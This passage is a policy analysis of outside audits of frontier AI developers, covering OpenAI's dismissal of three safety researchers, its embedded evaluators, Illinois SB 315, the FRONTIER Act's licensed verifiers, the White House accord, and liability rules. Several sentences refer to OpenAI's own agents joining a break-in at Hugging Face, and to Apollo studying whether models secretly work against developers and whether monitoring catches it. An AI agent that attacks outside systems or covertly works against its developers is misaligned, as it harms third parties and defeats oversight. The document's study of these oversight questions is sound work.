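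Before OpenAI announced any contracts with evaluators, it dismissed three of its own safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. About a week later, on October 8, they went public with a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

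Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said it had not told him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang warned that remaining staff would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

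OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said the breach went beyond what the three had described in their letter, and the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details, saying employment matters are private. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the alleged offence included sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

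Both sides connect the dismissals with information that reached outsiders, or that OpenAI believed had reached them, but they disagree about whether anyone broke a rule and whether a breach was the true reason for the dismissals. Outsiders can't settle this without the details that OpenAI is withholding. Korbak had expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The agreement that OpenAI signed with METR in November counts against this, though its terms were narrower than METR had proposed.

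The effect on other employees could be serious whichever account is true. An examiner depends on staff to explain what the documents leave out, and staff who aren't sure what they may say will tend to say little. Written rules on what employees can tell an examiner, with protection for those who follow them, would help the examiner and make real leaks easier to identify.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

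OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the task, they may use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, according to ITPro.

Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training and help to correct unwanted behaviour. This work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. It sounds closer to consulting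 than to auditing, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep the two strictly apart.

Critics say these terms fall well short of employee-like access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that Apollo's evaluators will work inside the company for four months, but that OpenAI can withhold information from them for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and will choose which staff they may interview. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

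OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that claim plausible and welcomes the choice of evaluators, but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's September pledge.

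His conclusion seems right, judging by the published terms. The length of Apollo's stay and the access to code and training data resemble AAL-2. But an AAL-2 auditor would also interview staff in departments such as security and product, and read records of how managers made decisions. The four evaluators have narrower technical tasks, and even together their work would leave much of the company unexamined, including how well it protects its model weights from theft.

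### Missing standards and changing models

In every examination described here, examiners have no agreed standard for deciding whether a developer is safe enough, and developers change their models faster than anyone can write reports about them.

Brundage and colleagues concede that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. They cite AEF-1, an early standard for evaluators that covers matters such as access, independence and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. It can be used to check whether an evaluator worked properly, but it does not define how much risk is acceptable. Auditors can use the company's own safety framework instead, though a weak framework is easy to follow.

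Examiners can establish facts without a safety standard, so the lack of one is a poor argument for keeping them out. METR could count the agents that joined the attack without deciding how safe a developer ought to be. An auditor can likewise establish whether a promised test took place, or whether managers released a model before the results arrived. But an auditor needs a standard to certify that a model is safe enough, and a government needs one to block a model. The lack of a standard is therefore a good argument against certifying frontier models today.

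A detailed standard written quickly could also backfire. Companies would aim at its measures instead of safety, and it might be out of date within months. Brundage and colleagues therefore prefer lasting goals combined with methods that auditors can change. But loose rules would let a company shop around for a lenient auditor, which their proposed "auditor of auditors" would have to prevent.

Their answer to the second problem is to monitor systems continuously and let findings expire. They report that in late 2025 outside assessments were still one-off snapshots, and companies often updated their systems without letting the evaluators reassess them. An expiry condition also works only if someone notices that the company has broken it. At AAL-1, that would usually mean trusting the company to report the breach itself.

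Experts have also not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. If Cedar adjusted its software every day and each adjustment cancelled the audit, the audit would soon be useless. But Cedar could weaken a filter and keep its clean report if only a new model cancelled the audit.

Expiry conditions are still worth having now, because they are easy to write and warn readers not to rely on an old result. But only a further check can show whether the changed system is safe, so embedded evaluators have an advantage over visiting ones. METR's work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, for instance, could let it see problems while the company is still training the model.

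Some findings stay valid longer than others. The results of a test of a model's hacking ability may be obsolete after the next update, but a company with poor security or a habit of overruling its safety staff is unlikely to change within a week.

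## Yearly audits against a developer's own safety rules

There is no agreed standard for how safe a developer must be, so the mildest compulsory audits use the developer's own safety framework. Each year an outsider checks whether the company followed it. Levi and colleagues report that Illinois became the first state to require this when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a step from transparency to verification, because earlier laws relied mainly on documents that developers write about themselves. The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would require nearly the same audit, and the White House accord has a looser, voluntary version.

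### What the Illinois auditor must establish

The text published by the Illinois General Assembly calls for an audit of compliance with the Act's whole section on frameworks. As in California, a large frontier developer must publish a framework and follow it. The section also lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which the company treats a model as dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of third parties to assess risk, and the risks from models the company uses internally. The auditor therefore has to check the framework for gaps as well as whether staff followed it.

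The same section imposes some duties that don't depend on the framework. A developer must publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could compare what Cedar's executives say in public about a model's dangers with what the company's own tests found. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection come under other sections, so the audit does not have to cover them.

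Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which overstates what the Act requires. The auditor doesn't have to test a model and could complete the audit without judging whether one is safe.

The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied", and must describe and explain any material deviation. The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material". If Cedar had promised 500 test attempts and its staff ran 490, most auditors would probably overlook the difference, but their response to 400 is harder to predict. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The report names everyone who worked on the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest and explains the methods, and the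 lead auditor signs it.

### Who does the audit and what they see

The developer hires the auditor, and the Act does not require the state to approve the choice. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The section on who pays the examiner discusses whether these rules are enough.

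Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditing has no such detailed standards yet, so the first auditors will probably have to adapt general methods from accounting.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to keep records good enough for someone else to check. The Act mentions materials but not interviews or access to computer systems, so an auditor who wants to ask an engineer why a test was cut short may depend on the company's goodwill.

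### Publication, redaction and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

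The Act does not let a company redact a report to avoid embarrassment, but officials would find it hard to tell when a company had interpreted the permitted reasons too broadly, because the Act entitles them only to the redacted version if they ask for the report. Its drafters evidently expected the state to obtain full copies sometimes, because the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed and for five years afterward, so the report should still exist if a court later orders the company to produce it.

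The Illinois Senate passed a version of the bill whose audit provisions match those of the Act. The General Assembly's text of that version allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. A developer is liable if it fails to have an audit or to follow its own framework. A bad audit report is not itself a violation, though it would be useful evidence of one. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the prospect of publishing a bad report is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

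### When the Illinois duties begin

Law firms have described the Act's timetable differently. Morrison Foerster says the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, adds that most operational requirements start by 2028. Under the statute, more duties start on January 1, 2027 than MS Law Group's summary suggests.

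| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement with the state and pay a fee | January 1, 2027 |
| Publish a report with each new model | January 1, 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | January 1, 2027 |
| Send summaries of assessments of risk from internal use | January 1, 2027 |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | January 1, 2027 |
| Write, publish and follow a framework | January 1, 2028 |
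| Hire an auditor every year | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, if later |

The Act sets the 2027 date for the disclosure statement. The next four duties in the table have no separate start date, so they begin when the Act takes effect. MS Law Group is right about the two duties that will probably take the most work.

The first audit reports may come well after January 2028. The Act sets a date for developers to start hiring auditors but no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor who began on the first day would also have almost nothing to examine, since the duty to follow a framework starts on the same day.

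### The federal version

The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit copies much of the Illinois wording. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives has the same bans on mutual financial interests and on pay that depends on results, the same provision for on-premises review, and the same 30-day deadline for publishing a summary and a redacted report. The audit requirement would apply from one year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

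The federal auditor would see more than an Illinois auditor, because the bill would give them timely access to records, staff and systems. They could question the engineer who cut the test short, for example. But the federal audit would be narrower. It would cover only compliance with the developer's framework, while an Illinois auditor must also consider whether the framework leaves out a required topic and whether the company's public statements are misleading.

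The bill is inconsistent about who sees the full report, though Congress could fix this with one sentence. One provision gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the US Attorney General a redacted version on request. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Together, these provisions seem to give the full text to the Under Secretary but not to the Attorney General, who would have to decide whether to sue.

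Penalties could be far heavier than in Illinois. The maximum is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that hired its auditor 60 days late could owe up to $60 million. The Attorney General and any state attorneys general who opt in to receive reports under the bill could also ask a court to order compliance.

If a federal audit requirement became law, developers might not need separate federal and Illinois audits. Illinois can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own Act if the federal rules on incident reporting and independent audits are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose to follow the federal rules instead and then broke them would also violate the Illinois Act.

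### The White House accord

The accord of September 29, 2026 is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Its four layers are the company's internal controls, the internal team that checks them, the external auditor and the board. The controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

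The last two layers go further than Illinois in some respects. Checking whether a filter works as intended goes beyond a compliance audit, which might establish only that staff installed the filter as promised. Illinois also has no equivalent of the board committee, and its Act does not require developers to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

But the accord leaves out most of what would make such an audit dependable. The National Law Review notes that it does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, how to test, what to report or whether to publish anything, and that no federal agency supervises it. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it does not name a common auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls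 it now examines, or agree a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the accord's wording supports her point.

A voluntary accord also covers only those who sign it. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

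CNA reported that the signatories met administration officials on December 3 and accepted some deadlines. By December 31 they are to hire the auditor, form the internal team and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. Because the standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, an auditor could start work before the company has settled what to check. OpenAI's November contracts with outside evaluators, which it counts towards the accord, do not include a review of its controls as a whole.

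The accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, it would have to write the missing definitions. The Illinois Act already has workable wording for several of them.

### Compliance and adequacy

A developer *complies* with its rules if it follows them. The rules are *adequate* if following them would keep the risk acceptably low. An audit can establish compliance without considering adequacy, so a developer can pass with weak rules or fail with strict ones.

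Suppose Birch and Cedar are each about to release a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. Both have published frameworks that cover all ten of the topics in the Illinois Act. (The figures are invented.)

| | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the framework | Hold the model back only if it can plan every step of making a weapon without human help | Hold the model back if biologists get useful help in more than 5 of 500 attempts, and finish all 500 before release |
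| What the company did | Ran 20 attempts, got useful help in 3 but never a complete plan, and released the model | Released the model after 300 attempts, then finished the other 200 a week later, with useful help in 3 of the 500 |
| Audit finding | Complied | Material deviation |

Birch's model gave useful help in 15% of attempts and Cedar's in 0.6%. Birch's figure comes from only twenty attempts, but the results still suggest that Cedar's model is safer. Yet Birch gets a clean report, while Cedar has to publish a bad one and could face a penalty for breaking its own rule.

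Cedar deserved criticism because it released the model before it knew the results of the last 200 attempts, which could have gone badly. But next year its lawyers might advise it to delete the number 500 from the framework and promise "appropriate testing" instead, since that is the easiest way to avoid another bad report. Strict, specific promises are the most useful to the public, but they are also the easiest for an auditor to catch a company breaking.

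Defenders of these audits can reply that the law limits how weak a framework may be, and that publication exposes a weak one. The Illinois Act does this to some extent. If Birch's framework said nothing about protecting model weights, the auditor would have to report the omission. Biologists could read Birch's rule and explain publicly why its threshold is far too high. Birch could not truthfully advertise strict limits. If Cedar dropped its 500 attempts, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

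These limits are weaker than they look. The Act requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches each topic, so a developer can meet the requirement by fully describing a poor approach. Cedar would have to publish a justification for weakening its rule, but nobody would have to accept it. A company might also redact the exact threshold for a biological test on grounds of public safety, sometimes with good reason, and outside biologists could not then criticise the threshold.

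The FRONTIER Act could set a firmer minimum. It requires the Under Secretary to issue regulations on the minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and to review them every year. The regulations must at least address the topics listed in the bill. Depending on how ambitious the official is, they might rule out thresholds like Birch's or do little more than repeat the list. The bill's auditor compares the developer's conduct with its framework but does not check the framework against the regulations, so the government would have to do that.

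Compliance audits are still worth requiring, because they can start before experts agree on how much risk is acceptable. If an auditor finds that managers often ignore the company's current rules, that is also some evidence that they might ignore better ones.

Yearly audits against a developer's own safety rules are a poor substitute for assessing the rules themselves. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed private verifiers to make that assessment, but only for developers in its top tier. That tier includes Cedar but excludes Birch, whose rules need assessment more.

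## Private verifiers licensed by government

Several American schemes would have government-approved private organisations judge a developer's safety rules. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire one, while California has enacted a voluntary scheme. The main difficulty is that verifiers may compete for clients by being lenient.

### Regulatory markets and private governance

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that legislatures lack the specialist knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that an industry left to regulate itself is not accountable to the public. In a regulatory market, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and requires companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators compete to find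 cheaper and better ways of reaching the outcome. For example, one might review a self-driving car's software, while another might rely on road tests.

The proposal's main safeguard against lax private regulators is the licence. The government grants it only to a regulator whose methods can achieve the required outcome, keeps checking the results, and withdraws the licence if they fall short. The government also has to keep the market competitive and watch for regulators that start to serve the companies they oversee.

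Judging private regulators by results works well for frequent harms such as car crashes, but badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a lax regulator's clients have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful regulator's clients have a 0.2% chance. The lax regulator would have an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 98% for the careful regulator, so a government that judged them only by results would probably renew both licences.

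A later version of the idea, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), would let developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. These bodies would check that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would gain protection from tort claims (civil lawsuits for compensation) over its customers' misuse of its models.

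Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough, because developers change their models almost weekly and researchers do not fully understand how the models work. He wants several private bodies so they can try different methods, and takes no position on which is best. A private body could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

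Under his proposal, the government would periodically audit and relicense each private body, and could revoke its licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations. A developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose its protection from lawsuits.

The protection covers only misuse by customers, so it would not have helped OpenAI if Hugging Face had sued over the July break-in by OpenAI's own agents. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

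### Getting a licence under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act adopts the licensed private bodies from these proposals but requires developers in its top tier to be assessed. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security grants the licences. A June draft gave this power to the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

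The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and measurements, how it would prescribe and check repairs, how it would keep its methods up to date, and which staff and subcontractors it would use. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable safety. Expert panels could advise on these decisions. No current method can ensure that a frontier model is safe, so the Under Secretary would have to interpret the safety requirement loosely or reject every applicant.

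The verifier would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose Cedar's model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, which is 100 expected deaths a year. If the verifier also expected medical research with the model to save 1,000 lives a year, the model could pass.

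This test has at least two problems. It does not require the verifier to check whether Cedar could cheaply remove most of the remaining risk, so a very useful model could pass without an obvious safeguard. The verifier would also have to estimate benefits that may be years away, using evidence largely from Cedar, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the verifier model and lists Ball among its fellows, praises the bill for combining one public standard with competing methods. But the standard is so loose that the choice of method could determine the result. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by using the bill's minimum requirements for assessments to specify, for example, how to count uncertain benefits.

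Assessments might also start late. A very large developer would have to hire a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client, or within 90 days of entering the tier, whichever is later. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027 and the first licence followed in July 2028, Cedar could wait until July 2029 to hire a verifier. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so the requirement would never take effect if the Under Secretary never granted one.

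### Reports and replies

Once hired, the verifier would assess the developer continuously. It would consider the developer's safety framework, its governance, and how it monitors and responds to risks, including those from models used only internally. The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose reasonable, narrowly tailored security rules, and the verifier would have to disclose any important limit on its access.

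The verifier would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. This would prevent the developer from softening the conclusions before the government saw them, but also from correcting factual mistakes first. If the verifier concluded from new information that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

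| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer describes its repairs to the verifier | Within 14 days of receiving the report | Within 7 days of receiving the report |
| Verifier gives an opinion on whether the repairs are adequate | Within 7 days of the developer's reply | Within 7 days of the developer's reply |
| Developer sends its response and the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Within 21 days of receiving the report |

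If Cedar received a regular report on March 1, it would have to reply by March 15, and the verifier would have until March 22 to give its opinion. By March 31, the Under Secretary would receive Cedar's account, and Cedar would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could see the full report and its supporting materials on request. This avoids the confusion in the bill's provisions on compliance audits. If an official thought Cedar had removed too much from the public copy, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule on the redactions.

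The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to repeat a verifier's tests, check whether repairs had worked or examine a developer after a serious incident. Repeating tests would be especially useful for checking the verifiers, since a careless verifier could not predict when the government would compare its findings with someone else's.

### When a verifier finds weak safeguards

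Suppose the verifier reports that Cedar's filters are inadequate and recommends better ones. The July text would require Cedar to describe what it has done or intends to do, but not to follow the recommendation. Cedar could reply that it intends to do nothing. The verifier would then give an unfavourable opinion, and the government and the public would learn of the disagreement.

The bill's civil penalties do not fill this gap, because the list of violations does not include having poor safeguards. The penalties cover failures such as not hiring a verifier, refusing it access, missing a deadline or misleading the government in a reply. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, the same as for the bill's compliance audits.

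A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could consider an emergency order. The July text therefore provides little between publicity in ordinary cases and drastic action in extreme ones. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

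Representative Trahan's revised outline, which she released on November 19, would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The outline would also expand independent verification and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. If the expansion reached smaller developers, it might cover Birch, which has lenient rules.

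A power to order repairs would be a large improvement, because the verifier's judgement would then matter even to a developer that cared little about bad publicity. The official should still have to consider the developer's objections, since verifiers can be wrong and unnecessary repairs can be expensive. This problem is worse under a standard as vague as the one in the July text.

### Revocation and protection from lawsuits

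The bill relies mainly on the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if the verifier departed from its plan in an important way, lost its independence, or broke its duties under the bill.

A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate repairs, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not make them. The Under Secretary could apply this rule before a disaster happened, because repeating a test could reveal the failure. This partly solves the difficulty of judging verifiers by rare events.

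The rule gives verifiers a strong, perhaps too strong, reason to report weaknesses. A cautious verifier might list every conceivable weakness so that it could later prove it had warned the developer, which could make the important warnings hard to find. Revoking a licence is also difficult in a small market. If there were only two licensed verifiers, removing one could leave developers without anyone to assess them, so an official might hesitate even when the evidence was clear.

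Lawsuits would add very little pressure on verifiers. The July text would make a licensed verifier immune from claims over losses from a catastrophic risk of any model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, a term defined as in the law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines and treatments. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and a verifier that had followed the bill and its regulations could not be held liable.

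Nobody could sue over damage to property alone. If a verifier took a bribe to approve a model that later caused $20 billion in damage to power grids without injuring anyone, the grids' owners would have no claim against the verifier. Prosecutors could still use general laws against bribery and fraud, but the bill's civil penalties apply only to developers.

Some protection from liability is reasonable, because one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt a small verifier, and few organisations would apply for a licence if they had to accept that risk. But Congress could provide much the same protection by capping damages for careless work at several times the assessment fee and leaving damages for deliberate misconduct uncapped.

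### Funding, state laws and the bill's prospects

The July text provides no money for licensing or supervising verifiers. It lets the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers, but only to cover registering them. Congress could provide the money separately. Without that funding, an office with too few specialists would have to decide whether every part of a verifier's plan was adequate, a kind of technical judgement that licensing private bodies was supposed to spare the government.

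The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed verifiers. The first report would be due a year after enactment, when there might not yet be any licensed verifiers.

The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases. The word "new" leaves some doubt about laws that states have already passed, but Trahan's office told reporters that the June draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

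The restriction on states in that draft would have expired after three years, but the one in the July text has no expiry date. Some people still describe the bill as if it had one. At a panel on December 1, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, criticised a three-year restriction because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies even more strongly to the July text.

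At the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for one national approach, saying that differing state rules burden companies, especially small ones. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Trahan's revision is closer to Butler's position. It would set a minimum and let states keep laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

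A federal minimum standard is the better choice while verification is so new, because states could try different ways of choosing and supervising verifiers, and Congress could later copy whatever worked. A developer might have to give several examiners much the same evidence, but states could avoid some of this duplication by accepting each other's reports.

The bill has not become law. Six representatives introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, and the House referred it to its energy and science committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI bill that could reach the floor in December. By the end of November, Trahan had published only an outline of her revision.

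Any bill that has not passed when the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Trahan's version may have better prospects if she reintroduces it. A Republican president would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

### California, Connecticut and Virginia

California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 provides for the voluntary designation of independent verifiers, and AB 1405 provides for the registration of AI auditors. Some older articles call SB 813 a failed bill or describe a draft that the legislature later changed. A group of experts working under Newsom's executive order N-9-26 was due to report in November.

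A register lets customers and officials see who offers audits, which is useful even if nobody has judged the quality of the work. Designation amounts to accreditation if the state vets verifiers before designating them. SB 813's scheme is voluntary, so developers in California can still operate without an outside examiner.

California's scheme could be more useful to companies that must be audited elsewhere. A developer that needs an auditor for Illinois, for example, might hire a verifier that California had designated and cite the designation as evidence of competence, although Illinois officials would not have to accept it.

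The July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably leave both Californian schemes in place, since it bars new obligations on developers but not voluntary designation or rules for auditors. The compulsory audit in Illinois is at much greater risk.

Other states are more cautious. Connecticut has chosen a pilot scheme, and Virginia a study. A pilot could provide evidence that the arguments so far lack, such as how often two verifiers agree about the same company. To measure this, officials would need at least two verifiers to assess the same developer independently, which would cost more than a single assessment.

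### An auditor of auditors

A licence or a place on a register shows that an examiner once met the requirements, but the examiner's work may get worse afterwards. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would keep checking the examiners.

One model for licensing private verifiers is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Accounting firms must register with the board before they audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The board sets auditing standards, inspects the firms and can fine them or bar them from this work. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years.

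The board's inspectors select some of a firm's past audits and check whether the evidence supported the conclusions. For AI, an inspector might open the file on Cedar's biological tests, confirm that the examiner observed 500 attempts, and repeat some of them. These checks matter because customers usually cannot tell a careful audit from a careless one when both end in a favourable report, and developers may even prefer the careless one.

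The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary several of the same powers. Verifiers and developers would have to keep full reports and supporting materials for at least five years, and the Under Secretary could read them or order someone to repeat the work. But the bill provides no fines for verifiers, so the Under Secretary would have few options between issuing a warning and revoking a licence. The bill also doesn't require a licence for its yearly compliance auditors, although their audits would cover more developers.

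Congress could improve the bill by placing both kinds of examiner under the same supervisor and adding smaller penalties. A supervisor who can impose a moderate fine will probably act more often than one who can only put a verifier out of business. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four, and regulators have since had good reason to worry about losing another.

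The comparison with accounting has limits. Accountants have detailed standards, so an inspector can often establish that an auditor skipped a required step. An inspector of AI audits would more often have to decide whether a professional judgement was reasonable. The supervisor, the verifiers and the developers would also recruit from the same small group of specialists, and an inspector who hopes to work for a verifier next year may be lenient with it. Banning such moves for a year or two would help, but it would make the inspector's job harder to fill.

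Supervision would also not remove every reason for leniency, since the developer would still choose and pay its verifier.

### Whether a certificate should help in court

The FRONTIER Act protects verifiers, but not developers, from lawsuits. Ball reasonably argues for protecting developers because a voluntary scheme has to give companies a reason to join, and certified developers would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law now expects. The public would give up some claims for compensation in exchange for better precautions.

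Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects to safe harbours, which protect a company from legal claims if it meets set conditions. A company with this protection may do only what its certifier requires. Fear of a lawsuit can make a developer fix a danger that no certifier has noticed, and a safe harbour removes that incentive. It can also leave victims without compensation.

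An invented example shows when each side is right. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a criminal will misuse Cedar's model and cause $40 billion of damage. Cedar could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt, so if the victims always win, its expected cost from lawsuits is $100 million a year. Cedar can buy a filter for $30 million a year, a monitoring system for $40 million a year, or both. Each safeguard halves whatever chance of misuse remains.

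If Cedar faced only lawsuits, it would buy the filter, which would cut its expected damages by $50 million. It would not add the monitoring system, which would cut them by only another $25 million. Yet the monitoring system would prevent $100 million of expected harm, far more than it costs. Cedar ignores most of that benefit because it could never pay for all the harm a catastrophe would cause.

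| Arrangement | Safeguards Cedar buys | Cedar's expected yearly cost | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | Filter | $80 million | $200 million |
| Safe harbour with a strict certificate | Both | $70 million | $100 million |
| Safe harbour with a lax certificate | Neither | $0 | $400 million |
| Both safeguards compulsory, lawsuits still allowed | Both | $95 million | $100 million |

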